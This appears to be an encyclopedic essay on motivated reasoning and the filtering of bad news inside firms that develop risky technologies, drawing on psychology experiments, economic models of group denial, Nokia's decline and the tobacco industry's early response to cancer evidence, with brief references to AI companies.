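# Motivated reasoning and information filtering among developers of risky technologies

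## What motivated reasoning and information filtering are

Motivated reasoning means judging evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants, without realising it. Information filtering is the loss, delay or softening of bad news between the people who first see it and the people who decide. Both matter when a company builds or sells something dangerous, because the company usually knows more about the danger than outsiders do and has more to lose by admitting it. There are well-documented cases in tobacco, oil, mortgage finance, the Space Shuttle programme and nuclear power. People now raise the same concerns about artificial intelligence (AI) companies, some of whose leaders have publicly said there is a sizeable chance that the technology ends in catastrophe.

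### One decision, four explanations

Suppose an engineer at a firm that makes gas heaters sends a manager a note saying that a valve may stick in cold weather, with a one in ten chance of injuring somebody in the first winter. The manager reads the note and ships the heaters on schedule. In January a customer suffers burns, the note turns up, and people ask what the manager was thinking.

The manager may have knowingly deceived the shops, which means saying something she believed was false or hiding something she believed was true. In that case, she thought the engineer was right but told the shops that the heater was safe. Or she may have convinced herself through motivated reasoning. In that case, she wanted to ship the heater, noticed that the engineer had tested only six valves, and came to believe that the danger was tiny. She never asked whether six valves would have been enough for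 her if all six had worked.

Sincere optimism is a low estimate of risk that the person's interests did not influence, whether or not it proves right. A manager who has seen no harm follow twenty such warnings, and who would have said the same about a competitor's valve, is a sincere optimist even if she is wrong this time. Calculated risk-taking means going ahead with an accurate view of the danger because the expected gain, to oneself or to others, seems worth it. In that case, the manager may have weighed the danger against the harm to households left without heating in January, or only against her bonus.

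The deceiver and the calculated risk-taker both believe the engineer but differ in what they tell other people, and one person can easily be both. The motivated reasoner and the sincere optimist both disbelieve him, and they may write identical memos. An investigator therefore needs several kinds of evidence, because the kind that exposes a liar does little to distinguish self-deception from honest error.

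| Explanation | Private papers | Own money or health | When the belief changes | Response to good and bad news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing deception | A higher risk than in public statements | Sells shares, keeps family away from the product | Private view follows the evidence, public line does not | Takes in both, conceals the bad |
| Motivated reasoning | The same low risk as in public, with much fault-finding over unwelcome tests | Stakes both on the product | When the interest changes, without new evidence | Accepts the good at once, wants more proof of the bad |
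| Sincere optimism | The same low risk as in public, one standard for all tests | Stakes both on the product | When the evidence changes | Wants the same proof of both |
| Calculated risk-taking | An estimate close to the experts', and a reason for accepting it | Accepts some exposure, perhaps with insurance | When the evidence changes | Uses both to adjust precautions or schedule |

Personal stakes are the hardest of these to interpret. A costly signal is an action that would have a serious downside for someone who did not hold the belief it expresses. A manager who puts the heater in her own child's bedroom probably does not believe it has a one-in-ten chance of causing injury. Her choice shows that she is sincere, but not that she reasoned well, because a stake also gives her a motive to hold the belief. An executive with all her savings in company shares has shown confidence in the product,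 but has also acquired a strong reason to feel confident. Timing is more informative. If the manager's estimate of the risk fell in the week the bonus scheme began, with no new tests, her interest in the bonus is the more likely cause. Experimenters use timing in a similar way, varying whether people learn what they stand to gain before or after they see the evidence.

Records of real cases seldom show how people treated both welcome and unwelcome results. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a review of lessons from past disasters, describes a stress test at Silicon Valley Bank. The bank's risk department found that its bonds were vulnerable to a rise in interest rates, then changed core assumptions in the model. About two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and a run on its deposits destroyed it. Kroll and colleagues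 blame a culture that rejected unwelcome information, and the timing looks suspicious because the department changed the assumptions after getting an unwelcome result. But people also revise models because the models are wrong. It would help to know whether the department ever re-examined its assumptions after a result it liked.

Calculated risk-taking should leave the clearest evidence, since someone who has weighed a danger can say how much of it is acceptable. American aviation rules, for example, allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) cite that figure as a model in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* and observe that no AI developer had explicitly set a comparable tolerance. A company without a stated tolerance may still be taking a calculated risk, but outsiders have little way to check the calculation.

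### Kunda's account of motivated reasoning

Much later work on self-persuasion rests on the psychologist Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), which reviewed decades of experiments and distinguished two kinds of motive. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, whatever it is, while people with a directional goal want a particular answer. Kunda argued that people with a directional goal still try to be rational, so their wishes shape belief "only to the extent that reason permits". They search memory for facts and rules that support the answer they want, sometimes combine these into new theories, and in effect ask whether the result would persuade a dispassionate observer. If it would, they believe it. If they cannot put together a decent case, they accept the unwelcome answer.

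People engaged in motivated reasoning feel that they are being fair. They do not notice that they have drawn on only part of what they know, or that they would have recalled different facts if they had wanted a different conclusion. Kunda describes this with a borrowed phrase, the "illusion of objectivity".

Her own 1987 caffeine study shows the effect. Men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Men showed no such pattern, and women showed it only when the article described the health risk as serious.

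The comparison with men is meant to answer an old objection. Critics in the 1970s had pointed out that almost any apparent case of wishful thinking could be ordinary inference from different starting beliefs. Smokers, for example, found the US Surgeon General's report on smoking less persuasive than non-smokers did, but perhaps they had already thought smoking fairly safe. In the caffeine study, the men presumably started with the same beliefs about caffeine as the women, and only the women had anything to lose. The comparison works only if that presumption is correct. Outside the laboratory, the objection still largely applies, because an executive who has spent twenty years with a technology has a stake in it and has also seen it work for all that time.

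In most of these experiments, people's wishes had a limited effect on their judgments. In a later caffeine study by B. R. Sherman and Kunda, participants read about research linking caffeine to the progress of a serious disease. Those whom the result threatened found fewer strengths in the methods, but they still told the stronger parts of the method from the weaker ones. Children guessing whether they would draw a picture card said yes more often when pictures earned points, but they also said yes more often when the pack held more pictures. Facts limit the bias, and vague facts limit it less. People rate themselves above average more readily on traits that are open to several definitions. By the same reasoning, a manager can fool herself much more easily about a disaster that has never happened and that nobody knows how to measure than about a valve that has failed in 1,000 of 10,000 tests.

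Kunda called the case for this mechanism "by no means ironclad". She raises the possibility that a wish only determines which question a person asks. Someone who wants to launch asks "is it safe?" and may then look for evidence that it is, since people testing any idea tend to look for instances that fit it. That would help explain why good intentions are a weak remedy. In experiments on how people judge research about the death penalty, telling them to be objective made no difference, but asking how they would have judged the same study with the opposite result removed the bias. Accountability also helps in some experiments, but only if people know about it before they see the evidence. Expecting an inquiry might therefore improve developers' reasoning, but the inquiry itself comes too late to do so if it is held after an accident.

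### How bad news gets lost on the way up

Managers can reason only about the information that reaches them. In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named people's reluctance to pass on bad news the MUM effect, from "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) describes their experiment. While each of 36 participants worked on a dummy task, an experimenter came in and said that someone who was not in the room should call home for either good or bad news. That person, played by an actor, then arrived. All but one of the participants mentioned the message. When the news was good, 82% also said so, but only 26% did when it was bad, even after the actor asked whether they knew anything more about the call.

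A follow-up in 1972 added a bystander. Half of the participants kept bad news from the person it concerned, but 85% told the bystander that the call had come and whether the news was good or bad. People seem more willing to share bad news with those it doesn't affect. Researchers disagree about why. Messengers may fear that the recipient will think less of them, but the results of *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, a later experiment with 309 people, fit better with a private fear of distressing the recipient.

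Even so, people do not always withhold bad news. Head and colleagues had 35 students play middle managers who had to relay budget decisions, and expected them to use memos to avoid delivering refusals in person. Instead, the students delivered refusals in person more often than they wrote or telephoned. However, they had been explicitly told to pass the news on, and they were passing it down to subordinates.

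Information about problems is harder to pass upward. Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, describe employees' widespread withholding of information about potential problems, and they treat it as a property of the organisation more than of timid individuals. According to NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence*, the silence persists because employees believe that speaking up brings trouble and changes nothing. The same article cites a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly. In 2003 Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin published interviews with 40 full-time employees recruited from part-time MBA classes. Psych Safety's *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* reports that 34 of them had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they thought important. The topic they most often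 withheld was the competence or performance of a colleague or supervisor. "At least once" is a low bar, and business students are not a representative sample. The choice of topic is more worrying than the count, because a warning about a product is very often also a complaint about whoever approved it.

News that people do pass on can lose detail along the way. The heater engineer writes "about one in ten, possibly more below minus ten degrees, based on six valves". His supervisor, who has one page for the whole product, leaves out the number and writes "some risk of valve sticking in extreme cold". The department's monthly summary lists the problem as "valve issue, under review", which gives no sense that anyone might get hurt. Nobody has lied, and each writer could defend the edit as good summarising.

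Punishment speeds all this up, even when it is rare, because people who hear that a colleague lost a project after reporting a delay learn not to report delays themselves. Leaders can also discourage bad news in friendlier ways. Kroll and colleagues recall that Meta's chief operating officer named her conference room "Only Good News".

Small losses at each level of management compound. Suppose four managers stand between the engineer and the chief executive, and each passes a warning on with probability 0.7, which is fairly conscientious. The warning reaches the chief executive with probability 0.7⁴, or about 24%. For it to arrive nine times in ten, each manager would have to pass it on more than 97% of the time. Softening compounds in the same way. If three managers each halve the engineer's estimate of a 10% risk, out of caution or politeness, the chief executive hears 1.25%.

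The first calculation assumes that the four managers act independently, which they rarely do. If they all answer to the same bad-tempered boss, they tend to speak or keep quiet together. A single warning then gets through more than 24% of the time, but if it fails, the next three probably will too. Adding a separate route helps more than making the managers braver. Campos and colleagues want AI companies to have an audit function isolated from peer pressure. If the engineer can also go to such an auditor, who tells the chief executive with the same probability of 0.7, the chance that the warning arrives by at least one route rises from 24% to 77%.

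### Fear at Nokia

At the end of 2007, the Finnish phone maker Nokia sold half of the world's smartphones. Three years later its share was about a third and falling, and it had no real competitor to Apple's iPhone. Vuori and Huy (2016) investigated why in *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process*. They conducted 76 interviews between late 2012 and early 2014 with top managers, middle managers, engineers and outside experts, and asked people at different levels to describe the same events separately.

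Nokia's leaders knew of the threat from the iPhone and had good specifications for it about a year before its launch. One top manager said his hair stood on end when he heard which operating system it would use. Top managers feared competitors and shareholders, while middle managers feared their superiors and one another but hardly worried about competitors. Informants described a chairman who shouted at people in front of their colleagues and an executive who pounded a table hard enough to send fruit flying. Staff repeated these stories, so even people who had never seen such an outburst feared one.

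Top managers feared Apple and pressed for touch-screen phones at once. Middle managers doubted the schedules but agreed to them. One recalled a supervisor telling him to move the data points on a chart to the right before it went to senior executives. Another unit hid its own delay in the hope that a different unit would slip first. A software manager who objected found that somebody else always said yes, and his responsibilities shrank. A top manager remembered that phones came out one or two years late but were always described as a month or two away. Because release always seemed so close, nobody began the repairs that would have taken six months.

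Several of the four explanations applied at Nokia at once. The middle manager who moved the data points did so knowingly. Top managers sincerely overrated their software because of such charts, but they knowingly misled others on another matter. "I couldn't say [publicly] that Symbian was no good", one admitted of Nokia's own operating system, because he feared for its sales. Middle managers heard the public reassurances too, and saw little reason to have a painful argument about a threat that their leaders played down. They also found their own reasons not to worry, much as Kunda would predict. They compared Apple's existing phones with Nokia's future ones, and dwelt on the first iPhone's lack of a fast 3G connection.

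This testimony comes from people who had lost, and both top and middle managers had an interest in the story. "They misled us" suits a top manager, and "we were afraid" suits a middle manager better than "I was protecting my career". Vuori and Huy checked the accounts against internal documents and e-mails, some written at the time, and showed their explanation to 23 informants, 21 of whom agreed with it. They also sent a summary to 331 former managers. All but three of the 37 who replied supported it, which is encouraging, but nearly 300 did not reply. The study covers a single company, and the bad news concerned deadlines, not danger. Still, it documents unusually well how bad news disappeared. Top managers may have held back bad news too. Aalto University's *Nokia had to weed out a culture of fear* reports that a later study by the same researchers found that a new board in 2012 got top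 managers to voice opinions they had been suppressing.

### How the two processes feed each other

In Kunda's account, the need for a plausible case limits wishful belief. Filtering weakens that limit. Nokia's top managers did not have to search their memories for signs that the software was nearly ready, because their subordinates kept supplying them. What the managers wanted to believe also affected what they heard, since they favoured newcomers with a can-do manner and listened less to people who, as one of them put it, "theorize issues endlessly". One top manager explained that they had believed the optimists partly because the alternative, giving up their own software and becoming a mere hardware maker, was "horrible".

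A leader in this position easily mistakes silence for safety. Suppose she initially sees a 20% chance of a serious flaw and believes that somebody at the bottom would raise a warning about any such flaw. If the warning must pass through four managers, and each passes warnings on with probability 0.7, hearing nothing should lower her estimate only to about 16%. If she assumes that warnings always get through, she lowers it to zero. Experience may not correct her for a long time. Vuori and Huy point out that a miscommunication on a flight deck has immediate effects, while a lie in a business can go unnoticed for months. With rare disasters, the delay can run to years. Meanwhile, each uneventful month makes breaking a safety rule look more acceptable, a process that the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance.

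Such a leader is sincere, so her private papers match her public statements and she keeps her shares. On most of the usual evidence, she looks like an honest optimist who had bad luck. The difference shows mainly in how she treated people who brought her bad news and whether she could check what everyone else told her. Nokia's top managers had too little software expertise to check what they were told. Vuori and Huy contrast them with Steve Jobs of Apple, who also frightened his subordinates but spent part of every day for six months helping to refine the iPhone's display. Even frightened subordinates would have had trouble telling him that the display was nearly finished when it was not.

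## Experiments and models that separate self-deception from honest error

Psychologists and economists have looked for ways to distinguish motivated reasoning from sincere optimism when both lead people to draw the same conclusion from the same documents. Economists have also modeled how self-deception could survive among intelligent people and spread between them.

### Same evidence, different conclusions

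Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence. A person multiplies her earlier odds on a claim by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose that Ruth and Karl manage the same product and a safety test goes badly. Both accept that a dangerous product is four times as likely as a safe one to produce this result. Ruth had thought danger and safety equally likely, so her odds of danger are now 4 to 1, or 80%. Karl has sold similar products for years without trouble and had put the chance of danger at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. His odds are now 4 to 19, or about 17%. Ruth wants to withdraw the product and Karl wants to keep selling it, although neither has made a mistake.

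Ines starts at 50%, like Ruth, but badly wants to keep selling, so she divides the odds of danger by 19, whatever she reads. Like Karl, she ends up at 17%. If a second test goes equally badly, they both move to odds of 16 to 19, or 46%, and no further tests will separate them.

The political scientist Andrew Little proved a general version of this in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*. In a natural model of people who want both to be accurate and to reach a particular answer, each person has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", an unbiased person who would hold identical beliefs after any evidence. Watching how people with different starting beliefs respond to news therefore cannot show which of them are biased. Showing that someone's views fit Bayes' rule does not prove that they are unbiased either, since Ines's views also fit it.

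Honest people also find fault with unwelcome tests, though this looks more damning. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the test rig is broken, in which case it reports "dangerous" or "safe" at random, and that a working rig is always right. When the rig reports "dangerous", Ruth still thinks there is a 10% chance that it is broken. Karl, who found the result much more surprising, now thinks there is a 53% chance. Had the rig reported "safe", his figure would have been under 6%. Karl will call a technician after a "dangerous" result but not after a "safe" one, even if he has no preference between them. A double standard of proof is therefore weaker evidence of motivated reasoning than it seems, unless the investigator also knows what the person believed beforehand and why.

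### Learning one's interest before or after the facts

To test for self-deception, experimenters can give everyone the same facts and the same stake in the conclusion, and vary only which comes first. A Bayesian who learns two things reaches the same belief in either order, because Bayesian updating multiplies probabilities and the order of multiplication doesn't matter. But a wish for a particular conclusion can bias only how a person interprets what they read after forming it.

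In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues varied when people learned which side of a lawsuit they were on. In each of 94 pairs, one participant played a motorcyclist suing for $100,000 after a collision and the other played the car driver. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, and knew that they had. Each privately guessed what a Texas judge had awarded, with a small bonus for a close guess, and the pair then tried to settle while their legal costs mounted. When participants learned their role before reading, the motorcyclists' guesses averaged $18,555 more than the drivers', and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned it only after reading, the gap was $6,936 and 6% of pairs failed to settle.

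Random assignment rules out different prior beliefs as the explanation. Lying is also unlikely, since the other side never saw the guesses and a slanted guess could lose the participant the bonus. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the study in a computer laboratory and found largely similar results. In a follow-up, Babcock, Loewenstein and Samuel Issacharoff asked some participants to list the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating. Only 4% of those pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others.

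*Bribing the Self* (2020), by Uri Gneezy and colleagues, applied the same idea to financial advice. Advisers recommended one of two investments to a client and earned a commission if they recommended a particular one. Some learned which investment carried the commission before they compared the two, and others learned afterward. Both groups had the same incentive to lie when they made their recommendation. Those who knew about the commission from the start recommended the investment that carried it more often, which suggests that they had persuaded themselves it was better. Advisers who had already decided that the other investment was better would have had to give knowingly dishonest advice to earn the commission, and fewer were willing to.

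Such beliefs may persist after the financial interest behind them is gone. The University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2016) published an account of another experiment, in which advisers chose among three risky investments, the riskiest of which few clients would want. The account reports evidence that commissions may go on biasing advice even after they have been abolished. If so, an investigator should not assume that someone who has sold her shares has also given up the opinions she formed while she held them.

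Not every interest has this effect. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, ran the order test on real American ballot measures that had supporters and opponents in both parties, so they could truthfully show either Democrats or Republicans in favour. In the first study, 1,500 people saw these endorsements before or after reading a reason to vote for or against. Participants showed many of the usual signs of bias, such as rating reasons that matched their existing view about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale. But their party's position did not count for more when they learned it before reading the reason, so the apparent bias may have been honest trust in their own side.

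In the second study, Little and Nunnari left out the parties and randomly assigned people to argue for or against a measure. Among people who learned their side only after reading the information, those who had to argue in favour reported a roughly 7% greater likelihood of voting for the measure than those who had to oppose it. Among people who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. Little and Nunnari also asked for opinions after each piece of information, and about half of the extra effect had appeared before anyone began writing an argument.

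This matters for companies because executives spend much of their time making a case to investors, regulators and recruits. Little and Nunnari suggest that politicians and activists may be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters. An engineer who only evaluates a product might judge it more accurately than a founder who has to pitch it every day, even if both own the same number of shares. This extrapolates from ballot measures, but researchers could test it inside a firm.

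The order test also cannot detect a wish that had its full effect before the experiment began, as Ines's did. Little and Nunnari accept that hardly any design could. They worry less about that kind of bias because people who keep receiving information eventually converge on the truth, whatever they wished at first. But when a disaster happens only once in several decades, convergence may take longer than a career.

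### Good news, bad news and forgetting

Experimenters can also get round the identification problem by asking questions for which they can calculate the right response. Michael Thaler first asked people for a guess such that the true figure was equally likely to be higher or lower. They then received a message saying "higher" or "lower", which might be true or false. Because they had just called the two equally likely, neither message gave them any evidence about whether it was true. Little and Nunnari report that people still tended to trust the messages that moved them towards what they wanted to believe.

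Several studies have used this kind of calculation to test whether people respond more to good news than to bad. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) summarises two early ones. David Eil and Justin Rao told people how they ranked against others for intelligence and looks, and Markus Möbius and colleagues did the same for intelligence alone. In both experiments, people adjusted their beliefs about their rank too little after bad news and came closer to the correct adjustment after good news. A significant minority paid to avoid learning their exact score. The asymmetry disappeared when the experimenters assigned ranks at random, so that a low rank did not reflect on the person.

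Later results are less consistent. Alexander Coutts (2019) compared news about people's abilities, news about money and news that people had no reason to care about, and found the same pattern of updating in all three. If people update unevenly even when they have no preference, the unevenness is poor evidence of wishful thinking. Kai Barron (2021) found no asymmetry for purely financial news, and average updating was close to Bayes' rule. So people may immediately discount bad news when it concerns some flattering beliefs, but this is not a reliable general tendency.

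Florian Zimmermann's *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs* (2020) may partly explain the conflict. Participants took an intelligence test in groups of ten and learned whether they had beaten three randomly chosen members of their group. Soon afterwards, both good and bad results affected what they thought of themselves. A month later, the good results still did, but the effect of the bad results had largely faded. An experiment that lasts an hour would miss this change. People also remembered bad feedback less accurately, although paying them for accuracy reduced the difference. In a company, this suggests comparing what a manager wrote on the day she received a warning with what she believed at the next budget round, because an honest reply to the warning proves little about her later beliefs.

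People may deceive themselves out of fear as well as vanity. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (2024), Jan Engelmann and colleagues asked participants to identify patterns on a screen, knowing that some patterns could bring an electric shock. Participants were paid for correct answers, and their answers did not affect whether they were shocked. Even so, they were worse at recognising the patterns that threatened a shock, particularly when the patterns were hard to make out. Higher pay for accuracy did not significantly help. Someone who works on a dangerous technology and cannot stop it alone is in a similar position, because a comforting belief can change only how she feels in the meantime.

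### From students to chief executives

Most of these participants were students or people who take online surveys for small payments. Executives have more experience, much more at stake, and staff whose job is to correct them. They also have more to gain from a mistaken belief and, as Kunda's account implies, are better able to construct a good argument for it.

The evidence on professionals is thinner, but it agrees with the student experiments. Stark and Milyavsky, who studied 468 students from twelve American law schools, note that earlier research had found overconfidence and self-serving ideas of fairness among practising lawyers as well as law students. Babcock, Loewenstein and Xianghong Wang surveyed people who negotiated teachers' pay in Pennsylvania. Union leaders and school boards chose different nearby districts as fair comparisons, each favouring their own side, and strikes were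 more common where they disagreed in this way. In a study that Bénabou also describes, Darwin Choi and Dong Lou found that mutual fund managers traded more aggressively after a good year, as if their confidence had grown, but did not become more cautious after a bad one.

*Bayesian or biased?* compared people's political beliefs with what an unbiased calculation would give, and found that people who scored higher on a test of analytic thinking came closer to the unbiased result. This counts against the popular idea that clever people are better at fooling themselves. But the participants were not defending a product they had built, and people who are may use analytic skill for a different purpose.

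The best-known test on chief executives examines how they handle their own stock options. Companies pay executives partly in these options, which give them the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. An executive cannot sell the options, and her salary and reputation already depend on the same company. Once the share price has risen well above the fixed price, the cautious course is to exercise the options, sell the shares and diversify. In *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (2005), Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate looked for executives who repeatedly failed to do this. One threshold they used was a share price at least 67% above the fixed price five years after the grant.

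Malmendier and Tate used data on 477 large American companies from 1980 to 1994. When executives held their stock options too long, their companies' investment depended more on how much cash the business had. One would expect this of executives who think the market undervalues their company's shares and so dislike issuing new ones. Malmendier and Tate considered whether these executives had inside knowledge, but on average the executives would have done about as well by exercising earlier and buying a broad share index. Some may have held on to reassure investors, or because they enjoyed risk, although neither motive explains the investment pattern so easily.

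Holding stock options too long, like having other personal stakes, is good evidence of sincerity, but it does little to distinguish motivated reasoning from sincere optimism. A similar test is whether mortgage bankers bought houses for themselves at the top of the market.

### Workers who choose to feel safe

In *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance* (1982), George Akerlof and William Dickens dropped economists' long-standing assumption that people want accurate beliefs because these lead to better decisions. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding a belief that clashes with one's other beliefs or conduct, such as thinking of oneself as sensible while doing a job that could be fatal. In the paper's model, workers care about how safe they feel as well as how safe they are. They have some power to choose what they believe, and a belief persists once chosen.

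The model has two periods. In the first, a hazardous job has no protective equipment, so a worker can do nothing about the danger except worry. In the second, somebody invents equipment that is worth its price, but a worker who has persuaded herself that the job is safe sees no reason to buy it.

Suppose that worrying throughout the first period is as bad for her as losing $400. The equipment will cost $50 and save her $200 in expected injuries. If she admits the danger, she suffers the $400 of worry and later gains $150 by buying the equipment. If she persuades herself that there is no danger, she avoids the worry but forgoes the $150, which leaves her $250 better off than if she had admitted it. A law that makes her buy the equipment would leave her better off still, because she would keep her peace of mind and also gain the $150, even though she would think the law pointless.

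The example shows how a person can be wrong about a danger for reasons that make sense to her, and why more information may not help, since warnings about the job compete with something she values. It is easiest to reach her before she takes the job, when she has no fear to quiet. However, Akerlof and Dickens treat the individual worker largely on her own, so more is needed to explain why a whole company ignores a warning.

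### How denial spreads through a group

Roland Bénabou's model supplies one. A group of people work on a joint project, and at the start everybody sees the same news about its prospects. Each person then either accepts the news or, if it is bad, suppresses it, perhaps by explaining it away or by avoiding the subject. Next, each decides whether to put effort into the project, and for a while lives with hope or dread about how it will turn out. Finally the results arrive. Each person's final pay-off is

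θ × [α × own effort + (1 − α) × average effort of the others]

Here θ is the value of the project, which is high after good news and low after bad, and effort is either 1 or 0. A share α of each person's outcome depends on her own actions, and the remaining 1 − α depends on her colleagues. Effort lowers her welfare by c, and suppressing bad news lowers it by m. The number s measures the strength of anticipatory feelings: someone who expects to gain 10 enjoys s × 10 in advance, and someone who expects to lose 10 suffers s × 10 in advance. If s is zero, nobody has a reason to deceive herself.

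Someone who has just heard bad news can accept it or suppress it. Suppressing it lowers her utility by m, and she also wastes effort on a bad project and suffers the harm that effort does to her. In return, she feels hopeful and is spared some of the dread of the damage her colleagues will do. The damage itself does not affect her choice, because it will reach her either way.

If persisting with a bad project does harm, θ is negative after bad news. When her colleagues are realists, they stop work, and there is little for her to dread. When they are in denial, they carry on and make the coming loss bigger, so facing the truth becomes more painful and denial more attractive. In the algebra, the part of her incentive to deny that depends on other people is

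s × r × (1 − α) × λ × θ

where λ is the proportion of realists among her colleagues and r is how confident she will be, after suppressing the news, that it was good. (This leaves out a factor for how heavily she discounts the future.) With θ below zero, each additional realist makes the expression more negative and weakens her incentive. Each additional denier strengthens it. Bénabou calls this the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle.

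The effect reverses if effort is still useful to others in bad times. Bénabou's example is a bank whose staff issue ordinary mortgages in a mild recession. Optimistic staff keep working, which makes the bad news less bad for their colleagues, who then have less need to deny it. He calls this group morale, to distinguish it from groupthink. The same optimism may therefore help a small start-up but become dangerous once the firm has grown and its projects can do serious damage.

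As an example of the harmful case, suppose five partners share equally in a project, so α is one fifth. If everyone works on it, each partner gains 10 if the project is good and loses 10 if it is bad. News is good 90% of the time. Effort and suppressing bad news each lower a partner's payoff by 1, s is 0.3, and nobody discounts the future.

Suppose bad news arrives and the other four partners accept it and stop. If the fifth partner also accepts it, she gets nothing and dreads nothing, so her total is 0. If she suppresses it, she loses 1 from the suppression, 1 from her effort, and 2 from the real loss that her effort causes. If she normally faces facts, she trusts her own memory and looks forward to the full 10, and that hope is worth 3. Her total is then −1, so she does better to accept the news.

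Now suppose the other four suppress the news and carry on. If she faces it, she loses 8 through their work and another 2.4 in dread, for a total of −10.4. If she joins them, she loses 10 from the project and another 2 from suppression and effort. Her hope is weaker this time because she knows she suppresses bad news, so remembering none is no evidence that there was none. She falls back on the 90% odds and expects a gain of 8, which is worth 2.4 in good feeling. Her total is −9.6, slightly better than if she faces the news.

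| Her response to bad news | Colleagues face it | Colleagues deny it |
|---|---|---|
| She faces it | 0 | −10.4 |
| She denies it | −1 | −9.6 |

Either pattern can persist because nobody gains by departing from it alone. The same five people could receive the same warning and either stop at no loss or continue and lose almost 10 each. With these numbers, both outcomes are possible for any s between 0.25 and 0.4. They always accept the warning if s is lower and always deny it if s is higher.

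Denial also makes good news less reassuring, because people who know that they suppress warnings can never fully trust their own optimism. Averaged over good and bad times, each partner in this example is 1.5 worse off in a group of deniers than in a group of realists. At the outset they would all vote for rules that protect dissenters, but once they have committed themselves and received bad news, they may all prefer the dissenter to keep quiet. Bénabou uses this reversal to explain why organisations should set up whistle-blower protections before they need them.

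The model's conditions for self-deception fit new and complex technologies that usually make money but occasionally cause a disaster, especially when the people who work on them cannot easily leave. Employees of the energy company Enron held on average 58% of their pension portfolios in its shares, and most never moved the money out, although they could have done so at nearly any point. Worse news makes acting on a false belief more harmful, which can lead people to give the belief up, but it also makes the truth more frightening. When people's fates are closely tied together, that fear can be strong enough to keep them in denial.

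### Why staff follow their leader

The partners in the example had equal influence. In most companies, an employee can lose her job because of a chief executive's mistakes, but her own misplaced enthusiasm does the chief executive very little harm. Bénabou extends the model to cover this case and finds that beliefs then spread mainly from leaders to subordinates.

The reason is easier to see if the four colleagues in the table are replaced by a single boss whose decisions do the same damage. The employee's best response still depends on whether others face bad news. If the boss faces it, the employee has little to fear from doing the same, but if the boss denies it, the employee has a large loss to dread and therefore a motive to deny it too. The boss's own prospects hardly change with what the employee thinks, so whether the boss faces or denies bad news depends on her own temperament and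 stakes. The employee influences her only in a narrow range where each of them suppresses bad news some of the time.

Bénabou's mechanism differs from flattery and from fear of punishment because the employee comes to share her boss's belief. An employee who flatters her boss knows that she disagrees and would say so in a private survey, but the employee in the model would report as much confidence as her boss. The mechanism could help explain why Nokia's middle managers persuaded themselves not to worry about Apple, although Vuori and Huy did not set out to test it.

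The model's result depends on several assumptions. People must care how it feels to anticipate the future, and they must be able to forget or reinterpret some of what they have seen. Zimmermann's and Engelmann's experiments lend some support to both assumptions, but neither gives a value of s for an executive. Bénabou also shows a similar result without these two assumptions, in a version where people prefer to find out later. There, avoiding information becomes contagious when it exposes others to more risk. The basic model also assumes that people are aware of their own tendency to suppress bad news. Without that awareness, self-deception is easier.

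A harder problem in applying the model to a real case is that it permits two outcomes from the same starting point, so it can explain equally well why a firm ignored a warning or why it listened. Bénabou noted that nobody had yet formally studied motivated thinking at the level of a whole firm or market, and he relied on case studies and official inquiries for support. His predictions about who will follow whom could in principle be tested, for example by checking whether staff opinions shift after a change of leader when the evidence stays the same.

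The assumption that everyone sees the same news matters most in practice. Bénabou made it deliberately, to show that denial can spread even when nobody has private information. In a real company, a warning may stop three levels below the chief executive, so an investigator has to establish what she had been told before asking whether she deceived herself.

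## Tobacco companies and the link between smoking and cancer

For decades, cigarette makers publicly disputed that smoking causes cancer, although many of their own scientists privately accepted it. Lawsuits have forced the companies to release more than 14 million internal documents, and in 2006 an American federal judge ruled that the largest of them had deceived the public. Campaigners generally call this lying. *Trust Us*, a report by the British anti-smoking charity ASH, argues that the controversy over smoking was "not the result of honest people who simply have different views". The documents support that view of the companies' public campaigns and of some senior people. They are much less clear about the thousands of others who worked in the industry, or about what individual chief executives had persuaded themselves to believe.

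### What insiders believed before 1964

By 1953 several studies had found more smokers among lung cancer patients than among other patients. Late that year, American researchers reported that tar from cigarette smoke caused tumours when painted on the backs of mice. In December the presidents of the leading American cigarette companies, including Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds, met in New York and hired a public relations firm. *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), a ruling by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit that summarises the trial evidence, describes an agreement that no company would hint that its cigarettes were safer than a competitor's. The public relations firm's planning memorandum ruled out any claim that a filter or a longer butt made a brand "less likely to cause you-know-what".

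Companies usually like to say their products are safer than their competitors'. It makes sense to stop if each claim would remind customers of the danger. The euphemism shows that everyone involved knew what the accusation was, but not that they believed it.

On 4 January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in newspapers across the country. It said that nobody had proved that smoking caused lung cancer, that the companies believed their products were not harmful to health, and that they would pay for more research. They maintained that the question was open for more than forty years.

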